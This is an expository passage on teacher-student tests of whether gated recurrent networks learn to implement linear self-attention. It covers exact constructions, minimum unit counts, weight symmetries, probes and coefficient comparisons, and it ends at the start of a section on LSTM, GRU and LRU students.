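# Teacher-student tests of whether a trained sequence model implements a given recurrent architecture

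## What a teacher-student test is, and the networks involved

A teacher-student test is an experiment in which one neural network supplies the correct answers for another. Researchers fix the design and weights (the adjustable numbers) of one network, the teacher, then run it on many inputs and record its outputs. They then train another network, the student, to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The training data include none of the teacher's weights. After training, the researchers examine the student and compare it with the teacher.

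The comparison is possible because the researchers built the teacher. Nobody has a correct description of the procedure that a network trained on photographs or text ought to have learned, so explanations of its inner workings are hard to check. With a known teacher, someone who thinks the student stores a certain quantity can compute that quantity from the teacher and look for it in the student. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), Thériault calls the arrangement a controlled environment for studying network behaviour. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) uses it for much the same reason, to study how examples constrain an unknown rule. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023), Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to sequence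 models, which process an input one element after another. They trained recurrent networks on the outputs of an attention layer and examined whether the networks had come to compute attention.

Training changes the student's weights in many small steps. The training loss measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's on the training data, often as the average squared difference. The optimiser is the rule for changing each weight based on the loss on a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of those changes. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step.

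### What agreement with the teacher can mean

If the training loss falls almost to zero, the safest conclusion is that the student matches the teacher on data like its training data. How closely their outputs match is called the student's fidelity, and researchers usually measure it as an average. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, define the error as half the squared difference between student and teacher outputs, averaged over the input distribution. Such an average can be tiny even when the networks disagree badly on very rare inputs.

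Teacher identification is the stronger claim that the student computes the teacher's function on all inputs, including inputs that are much larger than any in training or arranged differently. Zucchet and colleagues reported a very low training loss for their student but did not consider this enough to show that it implemented the teacher's function.

An even stronger claim is that the student uses the teacher's mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities the teacher computes and the way it combines them into its output.

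Two people can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit in different ways. One multiplies by 9, divides by 5 and adds 32. The other reads the answer off a printed card that covers every whole degree from −20 to 45. They give the same answers about the weather, but the card has no entry for boiling water, so the two methods compute different functions. Now suppose the second person replaces the card with a different recipe, which is to double the number, subtract a tenth of the result and add 32. This recipe also multiplies by 1.8 before adding 32, so its answers match the first recipe's at every temperature, and only the intermediate steps distinguish the two. For 20 degrees, one person writes down 180, 36 and 68, and the other writes down 40, 36 and 68.

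Both recipes count as one mechanism if we describe them only as "multiply by 1.8 and add 32", so a claim about mechanism has to name the intermediate quantities it is about. The problem of identifiability is how far outputs alone can settle such a claim.

Small networks show the same range of outcomes. Goldt and colleagues trained students with at least as many hidden units (the internal units between input and output) as their teachers, and measured how closely the incoming weights of each student unit lined up with those of each teacher unit. In one experiment the teacher had two hidden units and the student had five, so the student was overparametrised, meaning it had more units than an exact copy needs. When the units had an S-shaped response, the student specialised. Some of its units lined up with single teacher units, and the surplus ones carried no information about the teacher's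 output. When the same algorithm was used with rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, all five student units overlapped with the teacher's units and no such pairing appeared.

Thériault also compares separate training runs of the same student. If the runs resemble each other but have almost no overlap with the teacher, the student has settled on a pattern very different from the teacher's. Consistency between runs is therefore weak evidence that a student has recovered its teacher.

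### Origins in statistical physics

The teacher-student setup comes from the statistical physics of learning, a field that treats the weights of a network much as physicists treat the particles of a material. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out how to calculate the share of all possible weight settings that give the right answer on every example in a training set. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) credits Gardner with pioneering the teacher-student line of work and cites a 1989 paper she wrote with Bernard Derrida. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) traces two problems to that paper: how many random labels a network can store, and how many examples a student needs to recover a hidden rule that produces the labels.

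As examples accumulate, the volume of student weights compatible with them shrinks. Physicists found that in some models the student passes abruptly from poor to good performance on new inputs as this happens, much as water freezes at a definite temperature. This research peaked in the early 1990s and had little influence on machine learning at the time. In 2019, Goldt and colleagues described a surge of new interest, driven by the puzzle of why very large networks perform well on data they were not trained on.

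Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, explain that the teacher-student approach is attractive because the theorist knows exactly how the teacher generated the data and can work out the best that any student could do. They also note a drawback: the approach does not address data from a system about which nothing is known, or the choice between rival models of that system.

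In much of this work, the student and teacher share an architecture, so a researcher can compare them weight by weight. The weights of a recurrent student and an attention teacher do not correspond in this way, so the researcher has to look in the student for the teacher's intermediate quantities. This requires some knowledge of both architectures.

### State, linear updates and gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Anything it retains about earlier inputs has to be in the state. The simplest useful rule for changing the state is the linear update

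h_t = λ h_(t−1) + u_t

where h_t is the state at step t, u_t is a quantity computed from the current input x_t, and λ is a fixed number. Substituting the rule into itself gives h_t = u_t + λu_(t−1) + λ²u_(t−2) + …, so λ controls how quickly the past fades. With λ = 1 the state is a running total that loses nothing. With λ = 0 it holds only the present input. With λ = 0.9 an input keeps about 35% of its weight after ten steps. A state with many entries usually has a separate λ for each.

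A linear update can only add up scaled inputs. Gating supplies multiplication: the network computes two vectors and multiplies them together element by element. In the classic version one of the vectors has first gone through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it then works like a set of valves on the other. Zucchet and colleagues use a simpler gate without the sigmoid,

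g(x) = (W_m x) ⊙ (W_x x)

where W_m and W_x are matrices of weights and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. Its outputs contain products of input entries, such as x_1 x_2, which no weighted sum can produce. Their main student is a gated linear recurrent network with one gate between the input and the state and another between the state and the output.

Widely used recurrent networks combine these ingredients differently:

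- The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, carries a cell state and a hidden state. Its gates control how much of the old cell state survives, how much new content enters, and how much of the result passes into the hidden state.
- The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from Cho and colleagues in 2014, has a single state. An update gate z_t blends the old state with a new candidate, h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate h̃_t.
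- The linear recurrent unit (LRU), from Orvieto and colleagues in 2023, uses the plain linear update, with complex numbers for λ, and puts a gate only after the state.
- Mamba, from Gu and Dao in 2023, also updates its state linearly but computes the coefficients afresh from each input, so what it keeps depends on what it is reading. A further gate multiplies its output.

The gates in the LSTM and the GRU are nonlinear functions of the previous state, so the update as a whole is nonlinear. Mamba and the earlier S4 are state space models, a modern family of recurrent layers with linear state updates.

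### Linear self-attention as a recurrence

Attention is the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, and it has no obvious state. An attention layer turns each input x_t into a query q_t = W_Q x_t, a key k_t = W_K x_t and a value v_t = W_V x_t. It scores the current query against every key so far and outputs a mixture of the values, giving more weight to values whose keys score higher. Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer needs all the earlier keys and values for this, so its memory grows with the length of the sequence.

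Linear self-attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores:

y_t = Σ_(s≤t) v_s (k_s^T q_t)

Here k_s^T q_t is the score, a single number. The query q_t is the same in every term, so it can come out of the sum:

y_t = ( Σ_(s≤t) v_s k_s^T ) q_t

Each v_s k_s^T is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of the value times the j-th entry of the key. The query no longer appears inside the brackets, and the layer can therefore keep a running total S_t instead of the whole past:

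S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T,  y_t = S_t q_t

The total S starts as a matrix of zeros. If the first input has key (1, 0) and value (5, 7), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (2, 3), then S has the rows (5, 2) and (7, 3) after both inputs. The query (1, 0) retrieves (5, 7), the value stored under the matching key. The sum over past inputs, 1 × (5, 7) + 0 × (2, 3), gives the same answer. This regrouping fails with the softmax, because the exponential of a score does not split into a fixed-size key part and a query part.

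S_t is an ordinary recurrent state, and its size does not depend on the length of the sequence. For inputs with four entries, it is a 4-by-4 matrix, or 16 numbers. Each entry follows the linear update with λ = 1, and the amount added at each step is a product of two weighted sums of the input, which is what a gate computes. An attention layer of this kind is therefore a recurrent teacher, and its design is closer to that of a gated linear student than one would expect from the names.

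Much current work starts from the same recurrence. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, treat it as the canonical linear attention layer and describe its successors as modifications. RetNet multiplies the old state by a decay factor before adding to it, and GLA uses a separate factor for each key dimension. DeltaNet looks up what the state already returns for the new key and writes only a correction. The fixed-size state limits the computation needed for long sequences but weakens recall of particular earlier items.

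### Teachers the student can and cannot represent

Before training, a researcher can ask whether any setting of the student's weights would reproduce the teacher exactly. This is a question about expressivity, which is what a network could compute with some choice of weights, rather than learnability, which is what it learns to compute in practice. Physicists call the teacher's rule realizable if an exact match exists and unrealizable otherwise. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre makes the rule unrealizable by using a teacher larger than the student.

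In Sporre's simplest case, both networks are perceptrons, which output +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum. The teacher's sum runs over M random inputs, but the student receives only N of them and cannot distinguish the contribution of the missing inputs from random noise. Even if its weights match the teacher's on the shared inputs, the student errs on a fraction arccos(√(N/M))/π of cases, and more data or longer training cannot remove that error. The error rate is at least about 10% for a student with nine tenths of the inputs and at least 25% for a student with half of them.

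A teacher can also be incomplete. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study a student that imitates a teacher that lacks one factor in the true task. As they strengthen the missing factor, the student's error against the teacher stays exactly the same while its error on the task rises, so a student can match its teacher closely and still perform poorly on the task. They distinguish this from the failure of a student too small to imitate its teacher. In a test of mechanism, the teacher is by definition the correct answer, so it cannot be incomplete, but the student may still be too limited to represent it.

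According to Zucchet and colleagues, a gated linear recurrent network with a finite number of units can exactly reproduce any linear self-attention layer, but GRU layers cannot, no matter how many are stacked. So a GRU student's failure to match a linear self-attention teacher does not by itself show that the student was badly trained.

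## Proving that the student could implement the teacher

To prove that a student can represent its teacher, researchers give a construction, which is a set of explicit weights that makes the student's outputs equal the teacher's on every input. If the trained student then fails to imitate the teacher, they can attribute the failure to training rather than a lack of capacity.

A construction shows that the student can express the teacher, but not that it can learn to do so. The same limit applies to the results in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) on which formal languages recurrent networks can recognise. *Mind The Gap* (2025) explains that researchers can prove a good solution exists by compiling an algorithm directly into a network's weights, but that ordinary training still misses such solutions even on fairly simple problems.

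A student may also fail to match its teacher because it is too small, which is easy to mistake for a limit of imitation itself. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher is a model combined with a scaffold, an outer program that steers it. Students the same size as the teacher's model fell short of the teacher, but the gap shrank as the student grew across twelve sizes, from 0.10 to 11.5 million parameters.

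Whether a student can implement its teacher depends on where its adjustable weights are, as well as how many it has. Schlisselberg and Darshan (2025), in *The impact of allocation strategies in subset learning on the expressive power*, study students that can adjust only some of their weights, while the rest stay at random values. For example, a student that is a plain linear map with two outputs must match six numbers across three examples. With three adjustable weights feeding each output, it can always match the teacher. If one of the first output's adjustable weights is moved to the second, the first output has three equations and two unknowns, which in general have no solution.

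### The construction

The student of Zucchet and colleagues computes

h_t = λ ⊙ h_(t−1) + g_in(x_t),  y_t = D g_out(h_t)

where g_in and g_out are gates without a sigmoid, and D, the readout, is a matrix that forms weighted sums. The teacher computes y_t = S_t q_t, where S_t is the running total of value-key products. For inputs with d entries, the construction works as follows:

1. The input gate forms every product of a value entry and a key entry, v_i k_j. One of its two matrices computes the values and the other the keys. The gate also has to deliver the query, which is not a product, so the construction appends a constant 1 to every input and multiplies each query entry by it.
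2. The units that receive the products have λ = 1. They add up everything they receive, so together they hold the matrix S_t.
3. The units that receive the query have λ = 0. They keep nothing from earlier steps and hold only q_t.
4. The output gate multiplies each entry of S_t in column j by the j-th entry of the query. The readout adds these products along each row, which completes the multiplication of a matrix by a vector.

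With d = 1, the whole network has two units. Let the value weight be 2, the key weight 3 and the query weight 1, and let the inputs be 1 and then 2.

| Step | Input | Value × key | Memory unit (λ = 1) | Query unit (λ = 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 30 | 2 | 60 |

To compute the second output, the attention layer multiplies the query 2 by the keys 3 and 6, which gives scores of 6 and 12. The weighted sum of the values is 2 × 6 + 4 × 12 = 60. Both networks agree on every input because they evaluate the same polynomial.

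The network needs the input gate to store products of the form v_i k_j, and the output gate to multiply what it has stored by the current query. The result is stronger than older theorems on linear recurrent networks, which guarantee a match only in the limit of infinitely many units.

This construction needs many more weights than the attention layer it implements. Its output gate needs two matrices with d² rows and d² + d columns, so the number of weights grows as d⁴, compared with 3d² for the attention layer. For d = 4, the student has 924 parameters and the teacher has 48. Zucchet and colleagues also describe a smaller variant with a side gate, which multiplies the state directly by a weighted sum of the current input. This variant needs no query units, and its number of weights grows as d³.

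### How many units the student needs

The direct construction uses d² units for the entries of S_t and d units for the query, or d² + d in all. This is more than necessary. Written out in terms of the inputs, the teacher's output is

y_t = W_V ( Σ_(s≤t) x_s x_s^T ) W_K^T W_Q x_t

The key and query matrices occur only in the product W_K^T W_Q, so changing both does not affect the layer as long as this product stays the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the corresponding result for softmax attention, whose scores also depend on the two matrices only through their product.

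If W_V is invertible, we can also use it as the key matrix and compensate by making W_V^(−T) W_K^T W_Q the new query matrix. Keys and values are then identical, so v_i k_j equals v_j k_i and the stored matrix is symmetric. With d = 2, for example, the four entries are v_1², v_1v_2, v_2v_1 and v_2², and the student can store just three. A symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, which reduces the total to d(d+1)/2 + d units. For d = 4 this is 14 instead of 20.

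A teacher of low rank needs fewer still. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. If every matrix in the teacher has rank 1, the layer forms one weighted sum of the input for the values, one for the keys and one for the queries. A single memory unit and a single query unit are then enough, however long the input vector is. The general formula is

rank(W_K^T W_Q) × (rank(W_V) + 1)

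Zucchet and colleagues derive the formula by rotating the values and keys into coordinates in which all but the first few entries are always zero, then dropping the units that would have stored those zeros. At full rank, the formula gives d² + d again. For d = 12 and matrices of rank 6, it gives 6 × 7 = 42 units, while the direct construction needs 156.

These counts depend only on the teacher, so a researcher can use them to make predictions about the student before training it. A student with fewer units than the minimum should not reach zero error. As the student's size increases, its error should fall sharply near the predicted minimum, and this should happen at a smaller size for a low-rank teacher. A larger student may leave its surplus units unused, and the units that matter should all have λ at 0 or 1. In the main experiment, with d = 4, the trained student used 14 of its 100 units.

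If 14 units is the true minimum, every student of this design needs at least 14 to reproduce the teacher exactly, however it arranges them. A sharp fall in error at that size is therefore good evidence about capacity but only weak evidence for a particular arrangement. The prediction that a student with 100 units will use exactly 14 is more informative, because its capacity doesn't force it to use so few.

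### Which other architectures can do it

Zucchet and colleagues also worked out how many layers of several standard architectures would implement linear self-attention, and how many would implement their own gated linear student.

| Architecture | Layers for linear self-attention | Layers for the gated linear student |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 2 | 2 |
| LRU with an added input gate | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with small ordinary networks in place of the gates | no number suffices | no number suffices |
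| Mamba | 1 | 2 |
| LSTM | 1 | 2 |
| GRU | no number suffices | no number suffices |

The plain LRU has a gate only after its state, so the first layer's gate has to serve as the second layer's input gate. Mamba uses the input to compute the matrix that writes to its state, then multiplies that matrix by the input, and the result includes the key-value products that an input gate would supply. A side gate then multiplies by the query. In the LSTM, the candidate cell state can carry the keys, and the input gate, which multiplies the candidate, can carry the values. With the forget gate held at 1, the cell adds up these products, and the output gate multiplies the sum by the query.

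These results are slightly weaker than the original construction because the gates contain sigmoid and tanh functions. Both functions are almost straight lines near zero, so the constructions use very small weights to stay in that range and large weights afterwards to restore the scale. For example, to multiply 3 by 5 with a sigmoid, the construction first shrinks 3 to 0.03. The sigmoid of 0.03 is about 0.5075, and multiplying by 5 gives about 2.5375. A second unit supplies 2.5, and subtracting this and rescaling gives about 14.999. Smaller weights bring the answer as close to 15 as one likes, but no finite setting gives exactly 15. The LSTM version also needs several gates to take particular values at the same time, which suggested to Zucchet and colleagues that training would be less likely to find it.

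The case against the GRU starts from its update rule,

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Forming a product of two functions of the input would require z_t to represent one factor and the candidate h̃_t the other. But z_t also sets how much of the old state is kept, so the result would include an amount of the old state that varies with the input. Holding z_t at 1 removes the old state, but then z_t can't represent a factor. Zucchet and colleagues note that replacing the tanh in the candidate with the identity would offer a way around this. The candidate could then be made so large that the old state hardly mattered, and the next layer could correct for the resulting exponential growth.

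This argument is less conclusive than the table suggests. The candidate can contain the old state as well. With the reset gate at 1 and inputs small enough for the tanh to be nearly the identity, the candidate can be h_(t−1) + u_t, where u_t is a weighted sum of the current input. Substituting this into the update rule gives

h_t = h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t

The leak cancels, and the unit adds up products as a memory unit should. A second layer can multiply these totals by the query in the same way, but it also accumulates the results, so a third layer can subtract its previous input from its current one to recover the latest result. Three GRU layers can therefore come arbitrarily close to linear self-attention on sequences of limited length, using the same small-weight approximation that the LSTM needs.

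The limit on length follows from the GRU's bounded state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that a GRU blends its old state with a tanh output, which keeps the state between −1 and 1. With finite precision, such a state cannot hold a total that grows without bound. The LSTM's cell state is not bounded this way. They trained both networks to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM stayed accurate up to 256, while the GRU was already accepting strings with one b too many at 39. A GRU that fails to imitate linear self-attention is therefore limited by its design, but on short sequences, training may still be part of the reason it fails.

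### Whether attention can imitate a gated recurrence

In the other direction, plain linear self-attention cannot imitate every gated linear recurrent network. It can implement λ = 1 by summing inputs in its memory and λ = 0 by accessing the present input through the current query, but no value in between. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, classifies the plain layer as a memory without forgetting and the version with a decay factor as a memory with exponential forgetting.

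Decay closes the gap. Zucchet and colleagues let row i of the stored matrix shrink by a factor λ_i at each step and add biases to the layer. They then set the value to the input itself, every key entry to 1 and every query entry to 1/d. Each row of the matrix now holds d copies of one decaying total, and the query averages the copies, so the output obeys

y_t = λ ⊙ y_(t−1) + x_t

With λ = (0.9, 0.5), the input (10, 10) followed by (0, 0) gives the outputs (10, 10) and (9, 5), as the recurrence requires. Without the biases, the memory could hold only products of two input entries, not an input on its own. A layer that forgets everything at each step can supply the gates. Some published layers, such as RetNet, already have a decay, and *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes a forget gate that computes the decay factor from each input.

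A plain running total could produce the same result if the layer had access to its position in the sequence. The layer could add 0.9^(−s) u_s to the total at step s and multiply the total by 0.9^t when reading at step t, which gives each input the weight 0.9^(t−s). *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) proves more generally that a change of coordinates turns any recurrence with invertible update matrices into pure accumulation, but writing and reading may then depend on the entire past input. If writing and reading may use only the current input, the reduction depends on whether one fixed change of coordinates makes all the update matrices diagonal. Such a change exists exactly when each matrix is diagonalisable and any two of them commute. These recurrences correspond to linear attention in which a decay factor multiplies each past contribution. DeltaNet and RWKV-7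 generally fall outside this class because they correct their memory in directions that change with the input.

### Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

The construction is one of infinitely many settings of the student's weights that compute the same function. The others come from changes such as these:

- **Reordering units.** The units can change places if their λ values and all their connections move with them. In networks whose units feed one another, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes, the rows and columns of the recurrent matrix have to move together. Fourteen units have about 87 billion orderings.
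- **Swapping or rescaling paired rows.** A gate that computes (2x)(3x) gives the same result as one that computes (3x)(2x) or (2000x)(0.003x).
- **Mixing the query units.** Multiplying the query by any invertible matrix has no effect on the output if the output gate undoes it.
- **Splitting a product.** The product ab equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², so two rows of the output gate can do the work of one. With the 30 and the 2 from the worked example, this is (1024 − 784)/4 = 60.

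Which weight changes leave the output unchanged depends on the architecture. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows that if one branch of a gate passes through a nonlinear function, the two branches generally can't be swapped without changing the output. If that function is a sigmoid, scaling one branch up and the other down to compensate also changes the output. Even then, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the branch without the nonlinearity can be rescaled if the next matrix cancels the change.

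Different weights can also give the teacher a different memory without changing its function. In the worked example, exchanging the key weight 3 and the query weight 1 changes the memory from 30 to 10 and makes the query 6, but the output is still 60. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) shows that any invertible linear transformation of the keys leaves plain linear attention unchanged if the queries compensate. A search for the teacher's memory inside a student therefore has to accept any invertible linear transformation of that memory.

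Decay limits this freedom. Tumma, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found in *LinQuant* that keys and queries can be rotated together when the whole memory fades at one rate. If its columns fade at different rates, a general rotation mixes entries that must stay separate, and only rescaling each column is safe. In DeltaNet, rotations are safe but rescalings are not.

These freedoms rule out a direct comparison of weights. A student with gate weights 2000 and 0.003 is very far from one with 2 and 3, but computes the same function. Conversely, lowering one λ from 1 to 0.99 barely changes the weights but removes almost two thirds of an input's contribution after a hundred steps. Averaging equivalent networks does not help either. The pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) both multiply x² by 6, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25.

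Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, found a similar mismatch in trained networks whose tanh units do not permit arbitrary changes of coordinates. In a network that had learned to repeat a sequence, deleting one group of recurrent couplings left accuracy at 100%, while deleting another reduced it to about 64%. The first deletion is harmless only on that task, so many networks can nearly match a given network on its training data but differ from it on other inputs.

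Zucchet and colleagues conclude that recovering a teacher's exact weights from a trained student is nearly impossible. A comparison has to use quantities that stay the same when the weights change without affecting the network's output: the minimum number of units, the λ values of the units that affect the output, whether linear combinations of those units give the teacher's memory and query, and the coefficients of the polynomial that the whole network computes.

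## Training the student and checking what it learned

Zucchet and colleagues used a linear self-attention layer with d = 4 as the teacher and drew the entries of its value, key and query matrices from a normal distribution. The student was a gated linear recurrent network with 100 hidden units, far more than the 14 in the compact construction, and 100 rows in its output gate. Each input was a sequence of 32 random vectors, also drawn from a normal distribution, and the student saw each sequence only once. After about 50 million sequences, the training loss was 4.97 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to an output error of roughly 0.0002.

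### Why the low loss was not enough

No sequence appeared twice, so the student could not have memorised its training examples. But the loss covers only ordinary-sized inputs in sequences of 32, and it can miss two kinds of error.

One kind of error grows with the size of the input. Suppose one of the student's outputs contains an extra term, 0.00001 × x_1⁴. For inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the term adds only about 10⁻⁸ to that output's average squared error, but at x_1 = 100 the term equals 1,000. The other kind grows with the length of the sequence. A memory unit with λ = 0.9999999 loses about three millionths of an input by the end of a training sequence, but almost two thirds of it after ten million steps.

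A loss of exactly zero would rule out both errors, because this student and its teacher compute polynomials, and two polynomials that agree throughout a region agree everywhere. However, training only brings the loss close to zero.

Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, found the same problem in networks without recurrence. Their teacher, which had 512 hidden units, classified images of handwritten digits. Students four times as wide learned to imitate its outputs on 60,000 digit images, with a loss of about 10⁻⁴. On pictures of clothing, their loss was about 5. An attempt to reconstruct the teacher's weights from the students failed.

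Adding noise centred on zero to the images did not help. Such noise largely cancels in a weighted sum over 784 pixels, so the teacher's hidden units barely respond to it. The reconstruction was almost perfect once Beiser and colleagues added copies of the images with only positive noise and copies with only negative noise. They concluded that training loss poorly predicts whether a student has recovered its teacher.

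### Removing the unused units

Zucchet and colleagues examined the student's weights and found that many in the gates and the readout had become zero during training. A hidden unit whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, so they could delete it. They deleted all but 14 of the 100 hidden units and all but 13 of the 100 rows in the output gate.

After the deletions, the student used the same number of units as the compact construction and was small enough to inspect weight by weight. Researchers still have to work out what the remaining units compute. Deleting weights is harmless only if they are exactly zero, because a tiny weight that a researcher rounds down to zero may matter on large inputs.

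Of the 14 remaining units, ten had λ = 1, as memory units should, and four had λ = 0, as query units should. No training sequence was longer than 32 steps, so the loss could not compare the student with the teacher on longer sequences. The λ values extend the comparison to these sequences because a unit with λ = 1 keeps a running total over any length.

The student computed each λ as exp(−exp(ν)), where ν is a trained parameter. This formula can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either, so "λ = 1" means equal to 1 within measurement precision. Even so, a unit with λ = 1 could be adding up the wrong quantity.

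### Recovering keys, values and queries

The input gate's weights show what each unit receives. The ten memory units have zero weight on the appended constant 1, so they receive only products of two input entries. The four query units receive plain weighted sums.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the products contain the teacher's keys and values by fitting a linear regression that predicts every v_i k_j from the ten memory units' inputs at the same step. The regression left 4.52 × 10⁻⁸ of the variance unexplained. A second regression, predicting the teacher's query from the four query units, left 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ unexplained. Because the memory units sum their inputs, the regression weights that recover each v_i k_j at one step also recover the running total, S_t.

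These near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Four input entries have exactly ten distinct pairwise products (x_1², x_1x_2, ..., x_4²), and every v_i k_j is a weighted sum of those ten. Any ten memory units that receive linearly independent combinations of them can therefore reproduce the products v_i k_j of every attention layer with d = 4, including layers unrelated to this teacher. Likewise, any four linearly independent weighted sums of the input can reproduce every possible query. The regression therefore confirms that the student has kept all the information it needs, but it cannot distinguish one full-rank teacher from another. The information that distinguishes them has to be in the output gate and the readout.

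Researchers call this kind of regression a probe. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe recovers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, because they can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes probes that place large weights on directions with almost no effect on the network's behaviour, which it calls dead weight.

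*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used linear probes to recover features of the solution from a recurrent puzzle-solving model, with about 90% accuracy at the final step. But on Sudoku and maze problems, deleting the directions the probes found changed the model's behaviour about as little as deleting random directions.

The risk is smaller in the gated linear student because the deletions had already removed the units that had no influence. If 14 is the true minimum, every remaining direction must have some influence.

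### Comparing the polynomials

For a single input x, the teacher's output is (W_V x)(W_K x)^T(W_Q x), a polynomial of degree 3. The student applies gates in sequence, each multiplying two weighted sums, so its output is a polynomial of degree at most 4. Zucchet and colleagues expanded both polynomials and, for each of the four outputs, compared the coefficients of all 70 terms up to degree 4 in the four input entries. The normalised distance between the two lists of coefficients, averaged over the outputs, was 3.73 × 10⁻⁴.

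The training data affects this comparison only through the student's weights. If the coefficients are equal, the outputs are equal for inputs of any size. The remaining 0.04% still limits the claim, because a stray degree-4 term grows faster than the teacher's degree-3 terms. Making the input ten times larger multiplies the teacher's output by 1,000 and the stray term by 10,000.

The comparison also has a gap, because it uses the same x for the key, the value and the query. In a longer sequence the query also meets keys and values from earlier inputs. Consider two attention layers that differ as follows:

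- Layer A uses x_1 as the value, x_1 as the key and x_2 as the query.
- Layer B uses x_1 as the value, x_2 as the key and x_1 as the query.

For a single input, both layers compute x_1² x_2, so all their coefficients match. Both output 12 for the input (2, 3). If the input (1, 1) follows, layer A has stored 4 + 1 and outputs 5, while layer B has stored 6 + 1 and outputs 7.

The training loss rules out this error. Two such layers give different outputs on ordinary random sequences, so a student that had learned the wrong one could not have reached a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Zucchet and colleagues are right to conclude that the student identified the teacher's function, but the evidence for this includes the loss and the λ values as well as the polynomials.

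### Three rows that did not fit

Ten of the 13 remaining rows in the output gate had the predicted form, in which one factor reads the memory units and the other reads the query units. The other three rows mixed memory and query units.

Zucchet and colleagues added up the three rows' contributions to each output. A row of the gate multiplies two weighted sums of the state, so its contribution has the form h^T K h, where K is a matrix of rank 1. For each output, the three matrices added up to a matrix of rank 1, although such a sum could have rank 3. The summed matrices for the four outputs were also multiples of one another. A single row could therefore replace all three, and this row had the predicted form. Merging the rows raised the loss slightly, and a little more training brought it back down.

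The polynomials had already established which function the student computes. This step helps explain how the student computes it by showing that its multiplications all pair memory with query. The same method could miss rows that can be merged. If the student had split one product into a difference of two squares, the summed matrix would have had rank 2, even though one row could compute the product.

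After the merger the gate had 11 rows. The direct construction uses 16, one for each entry of S_t. A student can manage with fewer because its memory can be symmetric. For d = 2, multiplying a symmetric memory by a query seems to need four products:

y_1 = S_11 q_1 + S_12 q_2,  y_2 = S_12 q_1 + S_22 q_2

Three are enough if the network first computes p = S_12 (q_1 + q_2):

y_1 = p + (S_11 − S_12) q_1,  y_2 = p + (S_22 − S_12) q_2

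For d = 4, the same method needs ten products. The student therefore shares the teacher's mechanism if that mechanism is described as "add up key-value products, then multiply the total by the query", but it does not carry out the teacher's 16 multiplications one by one.

### How many units training needs

The 100-unit student had about seven times as many units as it used. To find out how much of that surplus was necessary, Zucchet and colleagues trained students on a teacher with d = 6 while reducing the number of hidden units and gate rows. The student identified the teacher only when it had about 54 units, twice the 27 that the compact construction needs for an exact copy. A 27-unit student could represent the teacher, but training did not find the right weights.

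The next experiment used a low-rank teacher with d = 12, made by removing half of the singular values of each matrix to leave rank 6. The loss dropped sharply when the student reached 42 hidden units, as the formula for low-rank teachers predicts. A student would need 90 hidden units to match a full-rank teacher of the same input size, even in the compact construction.

The symmetry that reduces the number of units in a full-rank student does not help here, because the six directions that determine the values and the six that determine the keys are generally all different. The 36 products between them are therefore independent, and each needs its own memory unit. Six query units bring the total to 42.

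The two sweeps seem to differ in how much spare width training requires, since the low-rank loss fell at the minimum width. This may be because a sharp fall in the loss is an easier standard to meet than full identification. Both sweeps measured only the loss, so they do not establish that the narrower students used the same arrangement as the 100-unit one.

Surplus units also help in networks without recurrence. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) trained ten students with eight times as many units per layer as the teacher, then merged duplicate units. The reduced networks had one or two more units than the teacher, and their loss was at least eight orders of magnitude lower than that of the best of ten students trained with the same number of units as the teacher.

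### LSTM, GRU and LRU students

Zucchet and colleagues next replaced the gated linear student with standard recurrent layers, again for a teacher with d = 6. Each student had a linear layer to embed the input, one or two recurrent layers and a linear readout. To stay close to the teacher's design, the researchers left out normalisation, skip connections and dropout (switching off random units during training), which are all common in practice.

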